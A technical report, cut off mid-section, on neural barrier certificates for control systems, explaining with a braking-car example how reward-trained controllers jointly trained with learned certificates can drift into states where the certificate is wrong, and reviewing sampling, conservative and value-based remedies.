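# How jointly trained policies exploit errors in neural barrier certificates

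## Barrier certificates, safety values and joint training

A barrier certificate is a function that proves a controlled system will never enter an unsafe state. It assigns each state a number whose sign separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Engineers want such proofs for robots, cars and drones because a few thousand simulations without a failure don't rule out failures in situations that weren't simulated.

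In a *neural* barrier certificate, the function is a trained neural network. The controller is often a neural network too, and many researchers train the two in the same run. The controller then learns from a certificate that is still wrong for some states, and it can end up steering the system into those states.

### The three conditions

The *state* s is the information needed to predict what happens next. For a car heading towards a wall, the state is its distance from the wall and its speed. The *policy* π is the learned rule that maps each state to an action, such as how hard to brake. The *dynamics* f give the next state from the current state and action, so the system moves from s to f(s, π(s)) in one time step. The designer specifies a set of initial states, where a run may begin, and a set of unsafe states, which the system must never enter.

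A function h is a barrier certificate for π if

1. h(s) ≥ 0 at every initial state,
2. h(s) < 0 at every unsafe state,
3. h(f(s, π(s))) ≥ 0 at every state where h(s) ≥ 0.

Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, use essentially this version, except that they learn the dynamics as well and so demand the third condition for every next state their model considers possible. The states with h(s) ≥ 0 form the *certified set*. The third condition is the *invariance condition*: every state in the certified set leads to another state in it. (Much of the literature flips the sign, so that positive means danger. In what follows, non-negative always means safe.)

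Safety follows by induction. Condition 1 ensures that every run starts in the certified set. Condition 3 ensures that a run in the set at one step is still in it at the next, so the run never leaves. Condition 2 excludes unsafe states from the set, so the run never reaches one.

Some definitions are stricter. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, require that, at every state that is not unsafe, h at the next state is at least λ times h at the current one, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. This implies condition 3 and also limits how fast a run may approach the boundary.

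In the car example, let time run in one-second steps. In each step the car covers a distance equal to its current speed, and braking then reduces that speed by up to 2 m/s. A distance to the wall below zero is unsafe. Suppose the policy always brakes fully. From 6 m/s the car travels 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 metres before it stops. Let h be the distance to the wall minus this stopping distance. If every run starts 20 metres away at 6 m/s, then h starts at 8, which satisfies condition 1. Past the wall h is negative, which satisfies condition 2. Each step reduces the distance to the wall and the remaining stopping distance by the same amount, so h stays constant during a run, condition 3 holds everywhere, and the car stops 8 metres from the wall.

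Now keep h exactly as it is and switch to a policy that brakes at half strength, losing 1 m/s per step.

| Step | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The car hits the wall. The invariance condition holds at the first four states of this run but fails at the fifth, 2 metres from the wall. A single failure breaks the induction, so the condition has to hold at *every* certified state. A function that satisfies it at 99.9% of them may still prove nothing, because a run may well pass through a state where it fails.

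The two runs used the same h with different policies. Condition 3 depends on π, so a certificate proved for one policy need not hold for another, even one a single training update away. It may still hold if the condition was met with enough slack, but this has to be checked. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) raised this problem in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, criticizing earlier methods that learned a barrier function first and found a policy afterwards, because the function may stop being valid once the policy is introduced. A certificate also depends on the unsafe set. As Lv and colleagues point out, an obstacle that appears after deployment can lie inside the certified set, which violates condition 2.

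### Some action, or this policy's action

A *control barrier function* has a weaker third condition. At every certified state, *some* action must lead to another certified state, but the current policy need not choose that action. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the continuous-time form and defines, for each state, the set of all actions that satisfy the condition.

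The car's h is a control barrier function because full braking always meets the condition. At 6 m/s, every action meets it at 20 metres, including not braking at all, but only full braking meets it at 12 metres. A policy that always chooses an action that meets the condition stays safe. Engineers often enforce this with a filter that replaces an unacceptable action with the nearest acceptable one, but the half-strength policy in the table had no such filter. A control barrier function shows that safe control is possible from the certified set, while a barrier certificate shows that a particular policy achieves it.

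Papers use the terms "barrier certificate" and "control barrier function" loosely. Jin and colleagues include the policy in their definition of a "control barrier function", so their function is a barrier certificate as this report uses the term.

### States that are already lost

At step 5 in the table, the car is at the wall and still moving at 1 m/s. It has not crashed yet, but it will travel another metre in the next step however hard it brakes. Luo and Ma call such a state *irrecoverable*, meaning that it is not yet unsafe but no policy starting from it can avoid the unsafe set. At higher speeds, the car becomes irrecoverable farther from the wall. A car that starts 10 metres away at 6 m/s and brakes fully from the start passes through distances of 10, 4 and 0 metres, all of which are allowed, and then crashes.

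A constraint that only forbids unsafe states is too weak to train or plan with, because by the time it rules anything out, there may be no acceptable action left. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows this in an emergency-braking task with a controller that plans five steps ahead and has no constraint on where the plan ends. By the fourth step, the car is braking as hard as it can and a violation is already unavoidable. A longer planning horizon removes the problem in this example, but the length needed depends on the car's speed and brakes.

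A valid certified set contains no irrecoverable states, since the policy stays safe forever from every state in it. This property makes the certificate useful, but it also causes much of the difficulty in learning one, because the designer can specify which states are unsafe but has no list of the irrecoverable ones.

### The safety value function

There is a second way to describe the same boundary. Let g(s) be a safety margin, a number that is negative exactly at the unsafe states, such as the distance to the wall. The *safety value function* of a policy π is

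V^π(s) = min over all t ≥ 0 of g(s_t), where s_0 = s and π chooses every action.

The safety value of a state s under a policy π is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts at s and follows π. From 20 metres at 6 m/s, the car's safety value is 8 under full braking and −1 under half braking. The optimal safety value is the value under the safest possible policy, and it is non-negative at every state that is neither unsafe nor irrecoverable.

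V^π automatically satisfies two of the three certificate conditions. It is negative at every unsafe state because the minimum includes that state's negative margin. It also satisfies the invariance condition, because each step along the policy's own run drops the first margin from the minimum, which cannot lower the value. The remaining condition, condition 1, holds for V^π exactly when the policy is safe from the initial states.

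The converse also holds. From any state in a certified set for π, the policy never reaches an unsafe state, so V^π is non-negative there. Every certified set for π therefore lies inside the non-negative set of V^π, which is the largest certified set the policy could have. In the car example, h is exactly the safety value under full braking, so the two sets coincide. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) proves a continuous-time counterpart, in which the safety value function of any policy is a control barrier function, though a bad policy gives a small certified set.

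These facts hold for the exact function. A *safety critic* is a neural network that estimates the safety value of a state and action. It usually learns from recursive equations that link each state's value to its successor's, and its estimates contain errors. Yang and colleagues note that the set of states a learned value function marks as safe need not be invariant.

### Why people train the two together

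If an engineer already has a policy, finding a certificate means searching for one function. An engineer who starts with a control barrier function can derive a policy from it by choosing actions that satisfy its condition. Usually the engineer has neither. Training the certificate requires knowing what the policy does in each state, but training the policy safely requires a way to tell recoverable states from unrecoverable ones.

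So et al. describe a related circularity in training control barrier functions. Many training objectives need a list of states on which h should be non-negative. If the list includes too many states, no valid function exists, and training produces a function that violates the invariance condition somewhere. If it includes too few, the certified set is smaller than necessary. The ideal list is the set of all states from which safe control is possible, but computing that set by the standard method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, also yields a control barrier function, which makes the training unnecessary. Grid-based versions of that method become impractical beyond about five state dimensions.

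*Joint training* starts with a rough policy and a rough certificate and improves both in the same run, updating them simultaneously or in turns. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey of the field, distinguishes three settings. The policy may imitate an expert controller, it may maximise a reward, or it may have no goal beyond satisfying the certificate, in which case the certificate conditions are the whole training signal for both networks. The reward setting is the most worrying, because the reward gives the policy an incentive, separate from the certificate, to go near the boundary.

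An advantage of joint training is that the policy can change to become easier to certify. The survey cites 2019 work by Chang, Roohi and Gao on Lyapunov functions, a related kind of certificate that proves a system settles at a target. They certified a larger region by training the controller and certificate together than by training a certificate for a fixed standard controller.

Searching for a policy and a certificate together is harder, though. An older approach restricts certificates to polynomials. Searching for the certificate or the controller alone is then a convex problem, meaning it has no misleading local optima, but Dawson and colleagues note that searching for both is not convex. Joint search is still difficult with neural networks. When Lv and colleagues added new obstacles to four benchmark systems, retraining the policy and certificate from scratch failed in most cases. Their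 method, which succeeded in all of them, first tries to repair the certificate while keeping the policy fixed, and changes both only if that fails.

In the 1940s Nagumo worked out when every trajectory that starts inside a set stays inside it. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, made barrier certificates a tool for proving safety without computing which states a system can reach. They could find polynomial certificates by convex optimisation, but warned that constructing a certificate is generally not easy and that even checking a given one is hard. The modern control barrier function followed in 2014. Proposals for neural Lyapunov functions go back to 1994, but Dawson and colleagues credit Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) with being the first to train a policy and a neural certificate together. Jin and colleagues did this with barrier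 functions in 2020. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, extended it to many agents, training with 8 and testing with up to 1,024. More recently, *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) describes learning barrier and Lyapunov certificates along with the policy.

### The problem

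Training usually tests the conditions at a finite number of states, often the *visited states*, which appear in the rollouts or replay data of the policies trained so far. Dawson and colleagues stress that a perfect score on such a sample is statistical evidence and not a proof. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) summarises a standard remedy for a fixed policy as a loop of training a candidate, passing it to a *verifier*, and training again if the proof fails. A verifier is a program that either proves a condition for every state in a region or reports where it may fail.

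In joint training, the policy changes along with the certificate, and so do the states it visits. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee covers data from the training distribution, not the states that the finished controller reaches when it runs on its own. They argue that this gap becomes negligible once repeated rounds of sampling and updating converge. That may be true if they converge, but a guarantee about a distribution is still weaker than a condition that holds at every certified state.

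Certificate errors are also likely to cause trouble where higher reward leads the policy towards them. During joint training, the updates to the policy and the certificate each depend on the other's current parameters, including any errors, a process called *co-adaptation* in this report. Suppose h is wrongly non-negative at some irrecoverable state, and the reward is higher in that direction. Training then pushes the policy towards that state, possibly through a region that no earlier policy visited and where no update enforced the invariance condition. The problem is how to end joint training with a certificate that holds at every certified state under the final policy.

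## Certificate losses computed only on visited states

Joint training uses gradient descent to reduce a loss that measures how badly the current policy and certificate violate the three conditions. Most methods build this loss from *hinge* terms of the form max(0, x). A hinge term is zero when its condition holds and otherwise grows in proportion to the violation.

### The joint hinge loss

The loss has one hinge term per condition and is the sum of three averages:

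1. over sampled initial states, the average of max(0, γ − h(s)),
2. over sampled unsafe states, the average of max(0, γ + h(s)),
3. over sampled states with h(s) ≥ 0, the average of max(0, γ − ḣ(s) − αh(s)).

Here γ is a small positive margin, α is a positive constant, and ḣ(s) is the rate at which h changes over time when the policy acts at s. The third term is a continuous-time form of the invariance condition. The condition lets h fall no faster than α times its current value, so h cannot fall where it equals zero.

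Qin and colleagues train with this loss but sum its terms instead of averaging them. They set γ to 0.01 and approximate ḣ by [h(s′) − h(s)]/Δt, where s′ is the state one time step Δt later. Without the margin, the third condition then becomes h(s′) ≥ (1 − αΔt)h(s), which has the same form as the stricter condition Lv and colleagues use.

When the loss is zero, every sampled state meets its condition by a margin, but the loss doesn't constrain any other state. Neural networks are fairly smooth, so states very close to a sample will probably behave like it, but this is an assumption about the network and becomes less reliable with distance.

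### What the gradients change

The policy appears only in the third term. That term's gradient changes the policy's actions at sampled certified states so that h falls more slowly there. In the car example, the policy brakes harder.

The certificate's parameters appear in all three loss terms. Suppose the third condition fails at a sampled state s whose successor is s′. A gradient step on h then lowers h(s) and raises h(s′) with nearly equal weight (9 and 10, respectively, for a time step of 0.1 seconds and α = 1). Lowering h(s) is correct if the system can no longer stay safe from s, and raising h(s′) is correct if it can still stay safe from s′. The third term can't distinguish these cases. Only the samples from the initial and unsafe sets tie h to whether a state is actually safe.

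Training can also remove a state s from the third average without improving the policy there, by pushing h(s) below zero. The first term prevents this at initial states, but no term prevents it elsewhere.

The same violation can lead to a better policy, a more accurate certificate, a smaller certified set or a certificate that is wrong in a new place, and the update usually produces a mix of these.

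The gradient also omits the policy's effect on which states the system visits, because Qin and colleagues backpropagate through the loss at states they have already collected and treat those states as fixed. The update corrects what the policy does at a state, but not the earlier actions that brought the system there.

### A car that outruns its certificate

The braking car makes this concrete, now in continuous time. The car is d metres from a wall, drives at v m/s and can brake at up to 2 m/s². The early policies never drive faster than 2 m/s, and training has arrived at the certificate

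h = d − v

Here v is multiplied by one second so that the units match. If the car brakes at rate b, then ḣ = b − v. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set γ to zero and make α large, so the third condition matters only in a thin strip next to the line h = 0.

The loss is zero for the early policies. They start with d at least as large as v, which satisfies the first condition. Past the wall, d is negative, so h is negative too. At h = 0 they brake fully, so ḣ = 2 − v, which is non-negative at every speed they use.

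Then a reward for speed starts to matter, and the policy learns to cruise at 6 m/s and, as before, to brake fully once h = 0, which happens 6 metres from the wall. Stopping from 6 m/s takes 6²/(2 × 2) = 9 metres, so the car hits the wall at √(36 − 24), or about 3.5 m/s.

| Cruising speed (m/s) | Distance where h = 0 (m) | Stopping distance (m) | ḣ under full braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
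| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | stops 0.75 m short |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | stops 1 m short |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | −1 | stops 0.75 m short |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 | stops at the wall |
| 5 | 5 | 6.25 | −3 | hits at 2.2 m/s |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | −4 | hits at 3.5 m/s |

The invariance condition fails above 2 m/s, but collisions begin only above 4 m/s. At 3 m/s the car leaves the certified set and h falls to −0.25, but the car still stops in time.

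A correct certificate would have been d − v²/4, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. The learned h = d − v is too conservative below 4 m/s and too permissive above. But both functions have zero loss on all the data the early policies can produce, so training on that data did not favor the correct one.

Lowering α to 1 would not guarantee that the car stops in time. The condition would then require a car at 6 m/s to start braking 12 metres from the wall, which is early enough for full braking to stop it. But the loss enforces this requirement only at sampled states, and no early run went faster than 2 m/s. Whether the policy network brakes at 12 metres when it first drives at 6 m/s still depends on how it extrapolates.

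### What the next update can do

The crash finally adds states at 6 m/s to the data, but few of them produce any loss. The unsafe term is zero at the wall because h is already −3.5 there, and the third term excludes states past the line h = 0. Only states in the strip just before that line produce a loss. With α = 10 the strip is 0.6 metres wide, and a car at 6 m/s crosses it in 0.1 seconds, so a simulator with 0.1-second steps would record about one state with a positive loss per crash.

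From that state, the update can make the policy brake up to 0.6 metres earlier, but it needed to brake 3 metres earlier. The update can also lower h at that state and raise h at the next one. Over many updates and crashes, these lower values can spread backwards along the run until h is negative wherever the car can no longer stop.

If a run starts at an initial state and ends in the unsafe set, and the loss covers every step of it rather than a random handful of its states, then no certificate can bring the loss to zero. With zero loss, the induction that proves safety would make h non-negative at the end of the run, where it has to be negative. A crash in the data therefore keeps the loss positive until the policy changes.

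But the correction comes only after the crash. A crash does little harm in a simulator, but no data collected after the final policy update can correct that update. If it raises the car's speed from 2 to 6 m/s, the finished car hits the wall even though the training log shows zero loss.

If the speed had risen gradually instead, a run at 3 m/s would have produced a positive loss without a collision. How much the policy should be allowed to change between certificate updates is a question about the order and speed of updates.

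### Untrained regions and changed policies

The car failed because training never enforced the conditions at high speed. A certificate that held for an earlier policy can also fail after the policy changes, even in a region with plenty of data.

Suppose the car still never exceeds 2 m/s, but it learns from a reward for smooth driving to brake at only 0.5 m/s² when h = 0. Now ḣ = 0.5 − v, which is negative above 0.5 m/s. At 2 m/s the car needs 4 metres to stop but has only 2, so it hits the wall at 1.4 m/s. This happens even though the certificate hasn't changed and training had sampled these states.

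The two failures need different remedies. If the policy has changed since the data were collected, recomputing the third term at the stored states with the current policy's actions reveals the violation before anyone drives the car. This requires a model of the dynamics, because the stored successor of each state reflects the old action. If the violation is in a region that training never visited, recomputing on stored states doesn't help, and finding it requires sampling new states.

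The certificate can also drift. Its parameters affect its values everywhere, so an update that corrects h at 6 m/s may introduce errors at 2 m/s. If training has already discarded the low-speed data, the loss won't reflect those errors.

### What a statistical bound covers

According to statistical learning theory, if a certificate satisfies its conditions on many independently sampled states, and the family of functions it came from isn't too flexible, then it probably satisfies them on most new states *from the same distribution*.

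Qin and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. They draw z trajectories independently from a distribution D and suppose that training finds a certificate and policy that meet every condition with margin γ on all of them. Let ε be the probability that a new trajectory from D contains any violation. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the N agents has

ε ≤ μ (log³z / γ²) R² + μ log(N log(4b/γ)/δ) / z.

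Here μ is a constant, b limits the size of the condition values, and R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the available certificates and policies could fit random labels. For common function families, R and the bound both shrink as z grows. But at the paper's margin of γ = 0.01, the factor 1/γ² is 10,000, so the bound may need very many trajectories to be informative. The paper doesn't calculate R for its networks.

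The more important limit is the one already mentioned: D is the distribution of the *training* trajectories, not of the finished controller's own runs.

A single policy update can make these two distributions differ completely. Suppose training on samples from runs of policy 5 produces policy 6. The bound then limits how often policy 6 picks a bad action at states that policy 5 visited, but policy 6 visits its own states when it drives. In the car example, violations have probability zero under the early distribution and occur in every run under the new one. This is consistent with the bound, which never covered speeds above 2 m/s. A weaker guarantee would still hold after a milder change. If no set of trajectories became more than C times as likely, the violation probability would be at most C times the bound. No such C exists for the car, because the probability of runs at 6 m/s went from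 zero to one.

Qin and colleagues argue that the gap becomes negligible once training converges, but they leave the analysis of whether it converges to future work. It might not, because the car could crash, slow down, stop producing data at high speeds, and then speed up again. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, describe the same assumption of training to convergence and object that collecting new trajectories can be expensive, and dangerous when a half-trained safety filter controls the system.

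A simpler option is to stop training, freeze both networks and run fresh tests. If 3,000 independent runs show no violation, the probability of a violation per run is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, regardless of how the networks were trained. This bound still allows rare violations, and it no longer applies once the policy is updated.

### Where the samples come from

In 2020, Jin and colleagues sampled uniformly from the whole state space instead of from the policy's own runs, and also sampled uniformly from the initial and unsafe sets. This sampling distribution doesn't depend on the policy, so a policy update can't move the system outside the sampled region. In the car example, uniform samples would have included high speeds from the start.

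The drawback of uniform sampling is that it weights errors by how much of the state space they occupy, while a policy can spend all its time in a small part of that space. For speeds up to 10 m/s and distances up to 50 metres, the certificate h = d − v is wrongly non-negative at about 7% of states, where even full braking cannot prevent a collision. Yet every run that cruises at 6 m/s and brakes at h = 0 enters this region.

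The state space also becomes harder to cover with samples as dimensions are added. Jin and colleagues used 500 samples per set for all their systems, from a pendulum with two state variables to a drone moving in a vertical plane with six. In six dimensions, an even grid of 500 points would have fewer than three points per axis.

Their loss has its own weakness, in that satisfied samples can cancel violated ones. They start from the worst violation in each set, which is the right quantity, but finding it is a hard optimisation problem, so they replace it with an average and apply the hinge to that average. If 499 states meet the condition with 0.01 to spare and one state violates it by 4.99, the average is zero and so is the loss. The loss above applies the hinge to each state before averaging, so that single violation would make it positive.

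Jin and colleagues recognise that a low loss doesn't prove the certificate is valid, so they add a verification step. They check each condition at the points of a grid, with a safety cutoff large enough to cover how much the function could change between points. This method is sound, but their numbers are doubtful. The cutoff has to be at least the function's maximum steepness times the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. In a six-dimensional box with sides of length 2, 500 points leave some state at least 0.54 away from all of them. Their cutoff of 0.0001 is then valid only if the function changes by less than about 0.0002 per unit of distance, which is implausibly flat for a network that has to separate safe states from unsafe ones. They also report that cutoffs anywhere from 0.1 to 0.00001 led to the same learned functions, although the grid and the network determine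 how large the cutoff must be.

The reported results are plots of simulated trajectories. For a cart balancing a pole, four of the five trajectories shown entered the unsafe region when the policy was trained only with a function that certifies reaching the goal. When it was trained jointly with a barrier function as well, all five stayed out. This is encouraging, but five trajectories can't establish that a condition holds over the whole state space.

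In 2021, Qin and colleagues switched to computing the certificate loss on visited states. In each round, they run the agents with the current policy, store the states and observations, compute the loss on random batches of 128, and update both the policy and certificate networks. A second loss, with weight 0.1, penalizes actions that differ from those of a conventional controller that heads for the goal.

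They also use random policies 5% of the time during data collection, but this only adds states close to those the current policy usually visits. Suppose the car picks a random action with probability 5% at each 0.1-second step, every random action happens to be full acceleration at 2 m/s², and its policy otherwise holds it at 2 m/s or slows it down. Getting from 2 to 6 m/s then takes about 20 random actions in a row, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶.

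Tests with simulated drones measured the *safety rate*, the average share of time that an agent keeps a safe distance from its neighbours. The tests also included an online correction that adjusts the action whenever it violates the learned condition.

| Drones | Maze, no correction | Maze, corrected | Tunnel, no correction | Tunnel, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.92% | 99.98% |
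| 32 | 98.69% | 99.87% | 98.66% | 99.88% |
| 1,024 | 97.41% | 99.56% | 97.27% | 99.46% |

These are good results for a learned controller, and much better than those of the methods they compared it with. They are also clearly not what a valid certificate would give, which is 100%. With 1,024 drones in the maze, a rate of 97.41% means that about 27 drones are too close to another at a typical moment. The correction reduces this to between 4 and 5, and is active in about 17% of the steps. Qin and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to states where the conditions don't hold although they held on all the training samples. (For SABLAS, a later method of the same type, researchers have measured such failures directly, as the account of adversarial search will show.)

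The correction relies on the same h, so it can only be as good as h. It would not have saved the car, which was already braking as hard as it could when h reached zero.

Both of these methods need a model of the dynamics to compute ḣ. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate*, do without one. They train the certificate on the transitions that the policy collects and use it as a constraint while the policy maximises reward. (The safety index of Ma and colleagues, another certificate trained alongside a reward-seeking policy, belongs with the question of update order.)

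Their main addition is a multi-step invariance loss. Applying the condition h(s′) ≥ (1 − αΔt)h(s) n times in a row means that h must be at least (1 − αΔt)ⁿ times its current value n steps ahead. A loss can also penalise violations of this longer condition. This helps in the car example. When the car is 8 metres from the wall at 6 m/s, h is 2 and nothing looks wrong one step ahead, but less than two seconds later the car is at the wall and h is −3.5. A multi-step loss links these two states directly, while a one-step loss passes the information back one state at a time.

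A drawback of longer segments is that the outcome after n steps depends on all the actions in between, which came from the policy that collected the data. Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe their loss as a balance between bias and variance. One-step targets rely on the current values of h, which may be wrong, while long segments are noisy.

They also put an importance-sampling weight into the policy's constraint. This weight is the probability of a recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so actions that are more likely under the new policy count for more. It accounts for the change in policy by using old data to estimate how the new policy would do. But the weights multiply over several steps, so ten actions that are each 1.2 times as likely under the new policy give a weight of about 6, and the estimate becomes erratic. The weights also can only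 rescale recorded data, so the estimate can't account for what happens at 6 m/s if no recorded run contains that speed.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues report near-zero violations in classic control tasks, robot collision avoidance and simulated driving. They also report that the certificates match the feasible regions on several tasks. The method doesn't prove anything about the final certificate, and the violations were measured on runs of the trained policies, where a certificate trained on visited states should do best.

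### Keeping the policy near the data

If certificates fail away from the training data, one remedy is to keep the policy close to that data. One method estimates how densely the data cover each state and action, and forbids any action where the density is below a threshold c. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows that this fails because an action can be common in the data and still lead to a state from which every continuation is rare.

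In their example, a player on a number line can go left or right and earns more for going right. The data cover both routes equally well. At the left end, they contain one well-covered action, staying put. At the right end, they are spread over many actions, so each one is rare. If a planner looks ahead no further than the well-covered stretch, it goes right for the higher reward. By the time the poorly covered end comes within its lookahead, the only well-covered action is to continue right. The planner fails even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics and the data distribution.

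The right end is to data density what an irrecoverable state is to safety, and the solution is the same too. A *Lyapunov density model* can assign to each state and action the lowest data density that the system will ever meet from there on, provided it chooses its later actions to keep that minimum as high as possible. In symbols (with the sign reversed from Kang and colleagues' version), this is

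max over later actions of min over t ≥ 0 of log P(s_t, a_t),

where P is the data density. This is the optimal safety value from before, with log density in place of the distance to the wall. As long as the system stays where this value is at least log c, it can always find a next action that keeps the density at c or above. Kang and colleagues prove this for a correct model.

The guarantee proved for a learned model is weaker. Training discounts the future by a factor slightly below 1 per step, so the guarantee loosens over time. With a factor of 0.99, a promised density of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.002 after 100 steps, even without learning errors. Replanning at every step renews the guarantee, and the discount can be dropped for systems that settle down.

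Kang and colleagues tested the idea with planners that use a learned model of the dynamics. In the hopper task, a one-legged robot has to hop to a target. With a loose threshold, the planner exploited errors in the learned dynamics and the robot fell over. With a strict threshold, the robot stood still, a behavior that the data covered very well but that did not get it to the target. With an intermediate threshold, it reached the target. At the best threshold for each method, their constraint earned more reward in all three tasks tested than either a plain density threshold or a limit on disagreement between several learned models.

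They didn't apply this constraint to a jointly trained barrier certificate, but its effect on the car is fairly clear. Data from the early policies contain no speeds above 2 m/s, so the constraint would rule out 6 m/s. Because the density covers actions as well as states, it would also rule out weak braking at h = 0 if the data contain only full braking there. This would prevent both failures but also keep the car from exceeding 2 m/s. To allow 3 m/s, someone would have to loosen the threshold or collect data at higher speeds, and the certificate would then have to be correct at 3 m/s.

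High density also doesn't imply safety, because crashes that are frequent in the data count as familiar. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model may be inaccurate even where data are dense. Their model needs a policy network to search for the actions with the best density value, and this search favours actions whose value the model overestimates. They counter this by penalising unfamiliar actions and using the more pessimistic of two networks, which leaves a milder form of the problem the model is meant to solve.

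### Lowering the certificate away from the data

The alternative is to leave the policy unchanged and train the certificate h to give low values to unfamiliar states. Tabbara and Sibai do this with a fixed dataset of safe and unsafe trajectories. At each safe state in the data, they sample random actions, predict the next states with a learned model, and add a loss term that pushes down the highest values of h among those predicted states. The usual hinge terms keep h from dropping at the safe states in the data. They then use h to filter the actions of a separately trained controller.

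The extra term covers only states one action beyond the data. For the car, with its data below 2 m/s, that means speeds up to about 2.2 m/s, so h at 6 m/s is still an extrapolation. This can still be enough, because if h is negative all the way around the familiar region, a filtered car can't reach the states farther out where h is wrong. But the loss lowers h without requiring it to become negative. Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee, and they note that they had to tune the term's strength for the certificate to classify unfamiliar states as unsafe more reliably.

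In a navigation task from camera images, the robot collided in 29% of runs without a filter, 14% with a plain neural barrier and 1.3% with the conservative one. Both filters also reduced how often the robot reached the goal, from 95% of runs to 60% with the plain barrier but only to 79% with the conservative one.

Pessimism about unfamiliar states doesn't always work so well. Tabbara and Sibai also tested an earlier method, the in-distribution barrier functions of Castañeda and colleagues, which labels the states that unlikely actions lead to as unsafe. In a simple two-dimensional navigation task, one controller collided in every run with this method and in none with the plain barrier. They explain that the training trajectories in this task lie close together, so the states the method labels unsafe overlap with states on safe trajectories.

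*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conservative approach gives up too much of the safe region, and avoids unfamiliar actions in another way. It builds the certificate h backwards from a safety margin, so that the value of a state is roughly the smaller of its own margin and the value of the next state in the data. Since several actions may appear at similar states, it uses a squared error that penalises values that are too low more than values that are too high. This moves h towards the best outcome among the recorded actions, and training never has to evaluate an action that isn't in the data.

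In simulations of a vehicle avoiding an obstacle, all with the same imitation-trained controller, 48.9% of episodes were safe without a filter, 92.5% with a plain neural barrier, 93.6% with the conservative one and 98.3% with Tayal and colleagues' barrier. The share fell to 94.6% when they trained their barrier through a learned dynamics model, a result that bears more directly on exploited errors. They attribute the drop to the model generating actions outside the data, which gives h bad training targets. They state that their barrier is not a formally verified certificate.

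### Does training against a certificate make it fail?

This leaves open how much of the damage comes from the policy's training and how much from ordinary errors that any policy would run into. To separate the two, an experiment could freeze a certificate and measure how often its conditions fail under the policy it was trained with, then train that policy further for reward against the frozen certificate and measure again. If the conditions fail more often than before, and more often than under an unrelated policy of similar skill, then training is steering the policy towards the errors.

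None of the experiments described here, by Jin, Qin, Kang, Tabbara, Tayal and their colleagues, makes this comparison. Tabbara and Sibai come closest by combining the same barriers with several controllers, which are imitation learners and offline reinforcement-learning methods. In the Swimmer task, a simulated robot has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. The table gives the normalised cost of violations, where values below 1 count as safe.

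| Controller | No filter | Plain barrier | Conservative barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe runs only | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| BEAR-L | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| COptiDICE | 1.65 | 1.40 | 0.19 |
| Imitation of all runs | 2.26 | 5.05 | 0.94 |
| BCQ-L | 2.82 | 4.69 | 1.40 |

The plain barrier made little difference to the three safer controllers and raised the cost of the two most dangerous ones. The increases are uncertain because results varied a lot between the three barriers trained for each method. In another task, Hopper, the plain barrier more than halved the cost of the most dangerous controller, from 3.09 to 1.34. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the Swimmer robot may stray further from the training data.

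The Swimmer results show that a fixed certificate's performance can depend heavily on the policy it is paired with. They can't show exploitation, because all five controllers learned from the dataset and never trained against the barrier. A policy trained against the barrier might be safer because it had adapted to the filter, or it might have found the places where the filter is wrong.

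## Errors in learned reachability values and how policies find them

The hinge losses connect h to actual safety only at sampled initial and unsafe states. Learning the safety value function instead gives every visited state a training target, computed from the state's margin and the next state's value. A crash then lowers the values of the states that led to it, back to the point where it became unavoidable. For the braking car at 6 m/s, that point is 9 metres from the wall.

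The resulting safety critic has its own errors, some from the equation used to compute its targets and others from training. A policy that maximises reward tends to find the errors that make dangerous actions look safe.

### The discounted safety Bellman equation

The optimal safety value satisfies

V(s) = min( g(s), max over actions of V(s′) ),

with g and s′ as before. In words, the worst margin from s onwards is either the present one or the worst one still to come under the safest action.

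Reinforcement learning solves such equations by iteration. It starts with a guess for V, computes the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. This is reliable if the update is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating a contraction leads to the same solution from any starting guess.

The update above is not a contraction, and the equation has false solutions. For example, if no margin is below −1, V = −5 everywhere is a solution, because the minimum of g(s) and −5 is always −5.

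Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, fixed this with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 (unrelated to the hinge margin γ):

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min( g(s), max over actions of V(s′) ).

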